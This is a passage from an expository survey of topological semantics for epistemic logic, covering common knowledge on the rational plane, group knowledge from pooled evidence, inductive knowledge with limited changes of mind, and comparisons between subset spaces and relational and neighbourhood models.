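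Van Benthem and Sarenac's example uses the plane of points with rational coordinates. Agent 1 observes a point's vertical coordinate exactly and its horizontal coordinate approximately, and agent 2 does the reverse. P is true everywhere outside a series of squares that lie along the horizontal axis and shrink towards (0, 0). The first n levels of knowledge hold at every point of the axis inside the nth square, but the next level fails at one of those points. At (0, 0), agent 1 knows that any given finite level holds, because a short enough interval avoids the squares where it fails. But every interval around (0, 0) contains the whole stretch of the axis inside some square, so agent 1 does not know that all the levels hold.

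Such squares exist because no finite level of knowledge implies the next on this plane. The plane's logic is S4 for each agent, with no axiom linking the two agents. If we combine two relational models into a grid in the same way, int₁int₂P becomes equivalent to int₂int₁P, and common knowledge reduces to int₁int₂P. This equivalence would be a strange law for knowledge, since a student can know that the teacher knows an answer while the teacher does not know whether the student knows it.

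The difference between the definitions does not affect the logic of fixed-point common knowledge. Writing C also for its operator, the standard relational system adds an axiom and a rule to S4 for each agent:

- Cφ ↔ (φ ∧ int₁Cφ ∧ int₂Cφ).
- From φ → (int₁(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ int₂(φ ∧ ψ)), infer φ → Cψ.

Van Benthem and Sarenac prove that this system is also complete for the rational plane. They left open which logic the infinite list has.

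The fixed point seems the better definition if common knowledge is meant to support joint action. At ∞, every item on the list is true, but neither general makes an observation that establishes the whole list.

### A topology for each kind of group knowledge

Common knowledge of P in the fixed-point sense is the interior of P in the intersection of the agents' topologies, which contains the sets that are open for both agents. The set C is open for both and lies inside P. Any other set with these two properties also solves the equation, so C is the largest of them. For the generals, the only sets open for both are the empty set, the set of all finite numbers, and the set of all worlds. At every finite number, it is therefore common knowledge that some message failed to arrive, but P is never common knowledge.

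"Both know" does not act as the interior operator of any topology, because it lacks positive introspection. For example, when exactly two messages arrive, both generals know P, but Ben does not know that Ann knows P.

*Distributed knowledge* is what the agents would know if they combined their information. Its topology is the *join* of the agents' topologies. For two agents, the intersections of one agent's open sets with the other's form a basis for the join. If the generals could meet, they would work out exactly how many messages had arrived, provided the number was finite. On the rational plane, a horizontal interval and a vertical one intersect in a single point, so the join is discrete and the two agents together know everything.

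Van Benthem and Sarenac consider a fourth notion, based on the usual topology of the plane. P is known at a point only if P is true throughout some small rectangle around it, which is a stronger requirement than common knowledge. They suggest that this notion may capture the philosopher Jon Barwise's idea of common knowledge as a shared situation, which he distinguished from the list and the fixed point. But they have doubts, because the definition works only when the worlds are pairs. No sentence built from int₁ and int₂ can express the notion, even with fixed points.

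### Pooling evidence that may be false

The join topology assumes that every observation is correct, but *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* applies it to evidence that can be false. A group's hard evidence is the intersection of its members' hard evidence, and its soft evidence is the join of their topologies. As with a single agent, group belief requires a justification, meaning evidence that no other evidence in the pool contradicts, and group knowledge requires a true justification.

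Under this definition, a group can know less than each of its members. In the paper's example, Daisy has been murdered and her husband Charles is on trial. He is guilty if he killed her or if he intended to, and in fact both are true. A juror and a detective have different evidence.

| Evidence | Who has it | Supports | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague says Charles asked about collecting life insurance | Juror | He intended to kill her | Yes |
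| A friend gives him an alibi | Juror | He did not kill her | No |
| A drunk witness saw him do it | Detective | He killed her | Yes |
| His love letters, which he forged | Detective | He did not intend to | No |

The juror's two pieces of evidence are compatible, since Charles could have intended to kill Daisy without doing it. The colleague's testimony is therefore a true justification for Charles's guilt, and the juror knows that Charles is guilty. The detective knows it too, from the witness. But if they pool their evidence, the friend's alibi contradicts the witness and the letters contradict the colleague. Each of the four possibilities, including innocence, is now supported by some combination of evidence, so together they do not even believe that Charles is guilty.

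Earlier authors treated this as an objection to the definition. Saúl Fernández proposed pooling only the agents' justifications, which ensures that a group knows everything its members know. But in this example, each single piece of evidence is a justification for the person who has it. By combining the two true pieces, the group would know that Charles both intended to kill Daisy and did kill her. It would also know the answers to both questions in every other world.

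No conversation between the juror and the detective could produce this knowledge, because neither can tell which of their own evidence is true. The main argument of *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief* is likewise that people cannot share only their fallible knowledge, because they cannot tell it apart from their other beliefs. They can share all their evidence, and the paper proves that each member then knows and believes exactly the propositions that the group "virtually" knew and believed beforehand. This result applies to propositions understood as fixed sets of worlds, such as the proposition that Charles is guilty. A sentence such as "the juror knows that he is guilty" can be true in a different set of worlds after the exchange.

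The argument is convincing if group knowledge means what the members could learn from each other. It is less relevant if we are asking whether the truth follows from the correct evidence scattered among them, as a historian might after finding out which witnesses lied.

The logic has Stalnaker's principles for each agent i and for the group A of all agents. Three more axioms connect them, where ★ is knowledge based on a true justification:

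- Bᵢφ → ★_A Bᵢφ. The group knows what each member believes.
- (★ᵢφ ∧ B_Aφ) → ★_Aφ. If a member knows φ and the group believes it, the group knows it.
- (★₁φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ★ₙφₙ) → ¬B_A¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ). The group never believes that its members' knowledge is jointly false.

These axioms are complete, and the logic is decidable. The logic with an operator for every subgroup is also decidable, but the paper leaves open which axioms are complete for it.

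### Learning with a limited number of retractions

An agent can also reach the truth by making a conjecture and giving it up if evidence refutes it. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, builds a theory of common knowledge for agents who learn this way. Each agent has an *information basis*, a family of pieces of evidence that forms a basis for a topology. This means that every world belongs to some piece, and whenever two pieces are true at a world, some piece inside their intersection is also true there. Each agent also has a *switching tolerance*, the number of times she is willing to change her mind.

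A method answers "yes" or "no" to each piece of evidence. It *decides W in the limit* if, at every world, it eventually settles on the correct answer. Suppose an agent watches a binary stream and W is "the stream contains exactly one 1". She can say "no" until a 1 appears, then "yes", and "no" again if a second 1 appears. After first saying "yes", she changes her mind at most once. W is the difference of two open sets, "at least one 1" and "at least two 1s", and is itself neither open nor closed.

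Namachivayam proves that this holds in general. An agent can decide W in the limit with at most n changes of mind after first saying "yes" exactly when

W = O₀ \ (O₁ \ (O₂ \ … \ Oₙ))

for some open sets O₀ ⊇ O₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Oₙ, where A \ B contains the members of A that are not in B. Given such sets, she finds the last one that her evidence entails and says "yes" if its number is even. If it is odd, or if her evidence entails none of them, she says "no". Since stronger evidence can only move her further along the list, she changes her mind at most n times after the first "yes". Conversely, given a method, one can take Oₖ to be the union of all the evidence that could bring about the kth change of mind.

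An agent can *inductively know* P if some true proposition W gives her a reason to believe P. Starting from true evidence, she must be able to say "yes" to W and decide it in the limit, with as few changes of mind as possible and no more than she tolerates. The evidence and W must together entail P. In one example, Bob checks whether Alice's account contains enough collateral for a loan. He cannot decide in the limit whether it will eventually always contain enough, because it might keep dipping below the required amount forever. But if he is willing to change his mind five times, he can decide whether it will dip at most twice and then always contain enough. If the account does behave this way, he can inductively know that it will eventually always contain enough.

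The worlds where an agent can inductively know P are again the interior of P, in a topology that depends on her tolerance. If her tolerance is zero, the topology is the one her evidence generates. If it is one or more, the differences of two open sets from that evidence topology form a basis. Raising the tolerance above one does not change the topology, because every nested difference is a union of simple ones, such as O₀ \ O₁ and O₂ \ O₃.

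This makes inductive knowledge very easy to obtain on the line. Each set containing a single speed, such as {51}, is a difference of open sets, because it is the whole line minus the open set of all other speeds. The new topology is therefore discrete, and a policeman who is willing to change his mind once can inductively know any truth about the speed. If the car is doing exactly 51, he could inductively know that its speed is a rational number by conjecturing from the start that it is 51. No reading would refute him, but only luck would lead him to this conjecture. As with the interior semantics, the definition requires only that a suitable reason exist, not that the agent have any way to find it.

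### Common inductive knowledge and coordinated attack

Let C be the weakest proposition that entails P and that everyone can inductively know whenever it is true. P can become *common inductive knowledge* when C is true. Namachivayam proves that C is the interior of P in the intersection of the agents' new topologies. If every tolerance is zero, C is van Benthem and Sarenac's fixed-point common knowledge.

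Lewis's account is stricter, because it requires a single true proposition, a *witness*, that everyone has reason to believe and that indicates to everyone both P and that everyone has reason to believe the witness. Suppose a bell rings zero, one or two times. Alice hears each ring, while Bob finds out only if it rings exactly once. Let P be "the bell does not ring exactly once". The only witness Bob can use is P itself, which he can believe until he hears otherwise. To use P, Alice would have to believe it at first, reject it after one ring and believe it again after two. P therefore works for both of them whenever it is true if Alice is willing to change her mind twice, but no witness does if she is willing to change it only once.

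Under Namachivayam's definition, P can become common inductive knowledge whenever it is true, as long as each agent allows at least one change of mind. Alice can rely on "it never rings" in one case and on "it rings twice" in the other. Namachivayam counts it as an advantage that the result does not otherwise depend on how many changes each agent allows.

But joint action can depend on that, as a variant of the *coordinated attack* problem shows. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed the original problem in 1990 using a logic of common knowledge. In Namachivayam's version, each agent either affirms P or suspends judgement, and can revise that answer within its tolerance. The agents may be unable to communicate, but they must all settle on the same answer at every world. They must settle on affirming P at one or more worlds, and never at a world where P is false. He proves that they can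 all settle on affirming P at exactly the worlds in W if and only if W is a nonempty subset of P and is, for each agent, a nested difference of n + 1 open sets, where n is that agent's tolerance.

In the bell example, the agents therefore cannot succeed if both tolerances are one, even though P can become common inductive knowledge. In general, agents can succeed only where common inductive knowledge is possible, and they can succeed everywhere it is possible if there are finitely many worlds and their tolerances are high enough. Namachivayam gives axioms for the whole logic and proves them sound, but their completeness is still a conjecture.

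The two generals can solve this version if each is willing to change their mind once. As long as the expected messages keep coming, each affirms that the first message arrived. When one fails to appear, the general expecting it suspends judgement for good. If any message is lost, both eventually notice and suspend judgement. If every message arrives, both affirm P forever. They succeed only at ∞, which is a difference of open sets for each general but open for neither. This would not help them choose a time to attack, because at every moment the next messenger might still fail to arrive.

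## Comparison with possible-worlds models

Topological models can distinguish the two definitions of common knowledge, while models with a single accessibility relation for each agent cannot. We can still turn any subset space into a relational model where every sentence keeps its truth value, as long as we change what counts as a world.

### Pairs as worlds

The relational model has one world for each epistemic scenario (x, U) of the subset space and one accessibility relation for each operator:

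- For K, (y, V) is accessible from (x, U) when V = U.
- For □, (y, V) is accessible from (x, U) when y = x and V ⊆ U.

An atomic sentence is true at (x, U) when the original valuation makes it true at x.

For example, suppose a space has two worlds, x and y, and the information states {x, y} and {y}, and A is true only at x. The space has three scenarios, so the relational model has three worlds. The relation for K connects (x, {x, y}) and (y, {x, y}), and effort leads from (y, {x, y}) to (y, {y}). LA is true at (x, {x, y}) and (y, {x, y}) but false at (y, {y}). Therefore □LA is true at (x, {x, y}) and false at (y, {x, y}), as in the original space.

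Heinemann states the general result in *Characterizing Subset Spaces as Bi-topological Structures*. It follows by induction on sentence length. For K, the worlds accessible from (x, U) are the pairs (y, U) with y in U, which are the pairs used in the truth clause for K. For □, the accessible worlds are likewise the pairs used in its truth clause.

The translation turns each pair of a state and an observation into a world. A speed of 51 describes only the car, but the world (51, (46, 56)) also includes the policeman's observation that the speed is between 46 and 56. One speed therefore corresponds to infinitely many relational worlds, one for each open set that contains it.

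### Relational models that no subset space produces

The converse fails, because some cross axiom models do not come from a subset space. Relational models built from pairs have further features, which Heinemann also describes:

- Effort never leads to a different scenario and back.
- Effort leads from a scenario to at most one scenario in any given cloud, and at most one scenario in any given cloud leads to it.
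- If every world in V is also in U, then effort leads from (x, U) to (x, V) for every x in V.

A cross axiom model with just two nodes can violate the second condition if both nodes are in one cloud and effort leads from one to the other. In a subset space, the two nodes would have the same world and the same information state, so they would be the same scenario.

Heinemann combines conditions like these into a theorem meant to characterise the models that come from subset spaces. One condition requires every cloud to contain a scenario where no further effort is possible. This is too strong because it excludes the real line, where every open set around a speed contains a smaller open set around that speed.

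Heinemann also treats the two relations as topologies on the set of scenarios, one for K and one for □. The cross axiom then corresponds to a *cover property*. If N is a K-neighbourhood of a scenario s, and each member of N is assigned a □-neighbourhood, then s must have a □-neighbourhood whose members all have K-neighbourhoods inside the union of the assigned sets.

Dabrowski and colleagues give a cross axiom model with eleven nodes in which the effort relation holds in both directions between two nodes with different theories. The table omits the steps from each node to itself.

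| Cloud | Node | True atom | Effort leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 6, 8, 9, 11 |
| 1 | 3 | C | 4, 7, 10 |
| 1 | 4 | C | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | A | 2, 8, 9, 11 |
| 2 | 7 | C | 3, 4, 10 |
| 2 | 8 | A | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | A | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | C | – |
| 4 | 11 | A | – |

Let φ again be L(A ∧ □(KA ∨ LB)). A is true at node 8. Effort leads from there only to node 8 itself, where the agent considers B possible, and to node 11, where the agent knows A. So φ is true throughout cloud 2. In cloud 1, A is true only at node 2. Effort leads from there to node 9, where the agent neither knows A nor considers B possible, so φ is false throughout cloud 1.

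Effort nevertheless leads from node 1 to node 5 and back. This is impossible in a subset space, where the information states of the two nodes would include each other and so be the same.

Dabrowski and colleagues list an effort step from node 8 to node 9. This must be a mistake, because φ would then be false in both clouds, and nodes 1 and 5 would have the same theory. They knew of no smaller model with this property, but Krommes's model has it with six nodes.

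### Why the valid sentences are the same

A *bisimulation* between two models pairs nodes of one with nodes of the other. Paired nodes must make the same atoms true, and for every step from one node of a pair, there must be a step of the same kind from the other such that the two steps end at paired nodes. It follows by induction on sentence length that paired nodes satisfy the same modal sentences.

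Every finite cross axiom model has a bisimulation of this kind with a model built from a subset space. We can build the space by repeating the staged construction from the completeness proof for subset spaces, using nodes of the cross axiom model as targets instead of complete theories. Whenever one of the two relations leads from a target to a node j, a later stage adds a world or a smaller set with j as its target. The cross property provides a target for each new world at every larger set. In the finished space, the bisimulation pairs each scenario with its target.

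For the eleven-node model, the construction can start from a world x₀ whose target at the largest set is node 1. Effort leads from node 1 to node 5, so a later stage adds a smaller set around x₀ with target 5. Effort also leads back to node 1, so another stage adds an even smaller set with target 1. Repeating this turns the loop into an endless sequence of shrinking sets, and the agent never returns to an earlier one. The same sentences of the language are true in the loop and in the sequence.

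The filtration argument shows that a sentence that is false somewhere in a cross axiom model is also false somewhere in a finite one, and it is therefore false somewhere in a subset space. This result and the translation into pairs together imply that cross axiom models and subset spaces have the same valid sentences.

Dabrowski and colleagues also use bisimulation to support the more specific claim that their eleven nodes realise exactly the theories found in their infinite model, but this claim is incorrect. In the infinite model, with the lettering used earlier, successive information states leave out b₁, then a₁, then b₂, then a₂, and so on. At a₁, φ can become true when the state leaves out b₁. φ cannot then become false again while B is still possible, because every later set in the sequence also leaves out a₁. From node 2, however, the agent can move between clouds 1 and 2 forever.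 The mistake affects neither the general result nor the eleven-node model's use as an example.

We need a richer language to express the difference between the two kinds of model. Heinemann (2013) set out to show this difference in *Subset Space vs Relational Semantics of Bimodal Logic*, and *A hybrid logic for reasoning about knowledge and topology* (2009) applies hybrid logic to subset spaces. Hybrid logics have names for individual points. If n names a single scenario, the sentence n → □(◇n → n) means that effort never leads from that scenario to a different one and back. This is true in every subset space, but it is false at node 1 when n names it.

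### Products of S4 and S5

The logic of subset spaces and the product logic S4 × S5 both combine S4 for □ with S5 for K, but they have different principles linking the operators. In a product frame, each node consists of a stage and a world. Effort changes only the stage, and the relation for K changes only the world.

| Principle | Subset spaces | S4 × S5 |
|---|---|---|
| K□φ → □Kφ | Valid | Valid |
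| □Kφ → K□φ | Not valid | Valid |
| (A → □A) ∧ (¬A → □¬A), for atomic A | Valid | Not valid |

We can picture a product frame as a full grid, with stages as rows and worlds as columns. The grid for a subset space has gaps, because (x, U) exists only when x is in U. For example, a policeman who knows only that a car's speed is in (46, 56) could narrow the range to (48, 50) if the speed were 49, but (51, (48, 50)) is not a scenario because 51 is outside that range.

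These gaps make learning possible. Since K satisfies S5, the second principle in the table is equivalent to ◇Kφ → K◇φ. If the truth of an atomic sentence A never changes, K◇A entails KA. The second and third principles together would therefore imply ◇KA → KA, so a policeman could find out that a car is speeding only if he already knew it. The product logic avoids this result by letting atomic facts change from one stage to the next.

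Hertling and Krommes describe a similar split between two kinds of model for S4 × S5. Besides product frames, they use *commutator frames*, which satisfy the conditions for both K□φ → □Kφ and its converse but need not be grids. The same sentences are valid on both kinds of frame, but some sentences have finite commutator models and only infinite product models, just as some have finite cross axiom models but are true only in infinite subset spaces.

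For two agents who each satisfy S4, decidability depends on whether one takes the product of relational or topological models. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek report in *Structures for Epistemic Logic* that the relational product of S4 with itself is undecidable. The topological product, which has no axioms linking the agents, is decidable.

### Partitions in economics

Economists usually model an agent's information as a partition of the worlds into cells, where the agent knows only which cell contains the actual world. Robert Aumann used such models to study what agents know about each other, and Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek note that his work translates easily into relational semantics. If we fix the information state U and ignore □, K behaves just as it would in a partition model where U is the cell containing the actual world.

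The two kinds of model differ when an agent could make different observations at the same world. In a partition, each world belongs to exactly one cell, so the actual world determines what the agent has observed. We can represent learning by dividing cells into smaller ones, but any two cells, even from different stages of this process, are either nested or disjoint. The readings (46, 52) and (50, 56) are both correct when the true value is 51, but neither interval contains the other, so a single process of refinement can't produce both.

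We can solve this problem by including the reading in the description of the world. "The speed is 51 and the reading is (46, 52)" then belongs to one cell, and "the speed is 51 and the reading is (50, 56)" to another. The translation of subset spaces into relational models does the same thing, because the clouds form a partition of the scenarios. A partition of scenarios can therefore represent whatever the policeman knows at a given moment, but we need the second relation to represent which cells he could reach by further effort. Dabrowski and colleagues introduce effort by contrasting it with partition models.

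### Neighbourhood semantics

*Neighbourhood semantics* gives each world x a list of propositions. The sentence ★φ is true at x when the set of worlds where φ is true is on that list. Zhong (2025) describes relational and topological semantics as special cases. In a relational model, the list contains every set that includes R(x). In a topological model, it contains every set that has x in its interior. Evidence models also fit this pattern, since the list for the operator E at x contains every set that includes a piece of evidence true at x.

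According to *Carnap's problem for modal logic*, neighbourhood semantics is the most general *compositional* possible-worlds semantics, meaning one in which the set of worlds where ★φ is true depends only on the set where φ is true. The paper also proves that, on infinite domains, no modal logic allows exactly the relational interpretations of ★. Some logics, such as S5, allow only relational interpretations, but not all of them. S5 requires every open set to be closed, and every such topology comes from an equivalence relation. S4 also allows non-relational interpretations, such as the interior operator on the real line.

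The operator K does not fit neighbourhood semantics if the worlds are just speeds, because whether the policeman knows at 51 that the car is speeding depends on his reading. If the worlds are pairs, K is a relational operator and therefore fits. Subset-space semantics is thus a special case of neighbourhood semantics on pairs, with extra structure that comes from the sets.

### Is topology only a redescription?

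The translation into pairs supports the objection that topology only redescribes possible-worlds models. It works even for the interior operator on the real line, which no accessibility relation between speeds can represent. On pairs, "knowable" becomes ◇K, which combines two relations and, like the interior operator, does not distribute over infinite conjunctions.

Özgün points out that standard relational models do not represent the grounds of knowledge. If we know which observations are possible, we can work out which worlds each leaves open and which further states an agent could reach. Wáng and Ågotnes (2013) similarly emphasise that subset models explicitly represent the possible results of effort.

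This reply is convincing for the radar. Someone who starts with relations has to stipulate that effort is transitive and that the cross property holds. In a subset space, both follow because effort leads from a set to one of its subsets. The sets also help in finding proofs. Elbl notes that the natural proof rule for the cross property introduces new worlds, whereas the conditions on Elbl's version of subset spaces only require adding relations that existing ones imply.

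Accessibility can also come from sources other than topology. As Dabrowski and colleagues mention, models of distributed computing define what a processor knows by its local history. Two states are accessible from each other if the processor has the same local history in both. Subset spaces add a representation of evidence that the agent does not yet have.

The explanation is also only as good as the reasons for choosing a particular family of sets. The open intervals come from the way the policeman's radar works, but the main reason for requiring an extremally disconnected space is that it makes axiom .2 valid and prevents contradictory beliefs under one definition of belief. Without an independent reason to think that the available evidence has this structure, the topology only restates the axiom.

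### Logical omniscience

Replacing accessibility with evidence does not solve the problem of logical omniscience, which van Benthem and Sarenac call "endemic to logical approaches as such". Suppose φ entails ψ, so that ψ is true wherever φ is. Then:

- If φ is true throughout the information state, so is ψ. Therefore Kφ entails Kψ.
- Any open set inside φ is also inside ψ. Therefore int φ entails int ψ.
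- Any dense open set inside φ is also inside ψ. An agent who believes φ in the dense-open sense therefore believes ψ.

All three operators also obey the conjunction law, so an agent who believes every premise of a proof believes its conclusion, however hard the proof is to find.

In evidence models, "having evidence for φ" is weaker, since it requires only that at least one piece of evidence, true or false, supports φ. Suppose the policeman's readings are (40, 45), (46, 56) and (50, 60). He has evidence that the speed is under 45 and evidence that it is over 46. He has no evidence for the conjunction, because no speed satisfies both and no piece of evidence is empty. Conflicting evidence therefore does not give him evidence for everything.

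The conjunction law can also fail when the evidence is consistent. The policeman has evidence that the speed is over 50, from the reading (50, 60), and evidence that it is under 56, from the reading (46, 56). But neither reading alone supports "between 50 and 56", so he has only combined evidence for it.

This removes only part of the problem. A piece of evidence that supports φ also supports everything φ entails, and the trivial piece X supports every tautology. Neighbourhood semantics can avoid both results by leaving the relevant propositions off the list. But if φ and ψ are true at exactly the same worlds, they express the same proposition, so ★φ and ★ψ have the same truth value. No compositional semantics based on sets of worlds can avoid this. Adding worlds where a contradiction is true, as Sedlár does, can distinguish some sentences that are equivalent in classical logic, but the problem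 remains for any two sentences true at exactly the same worlds in the larger set.
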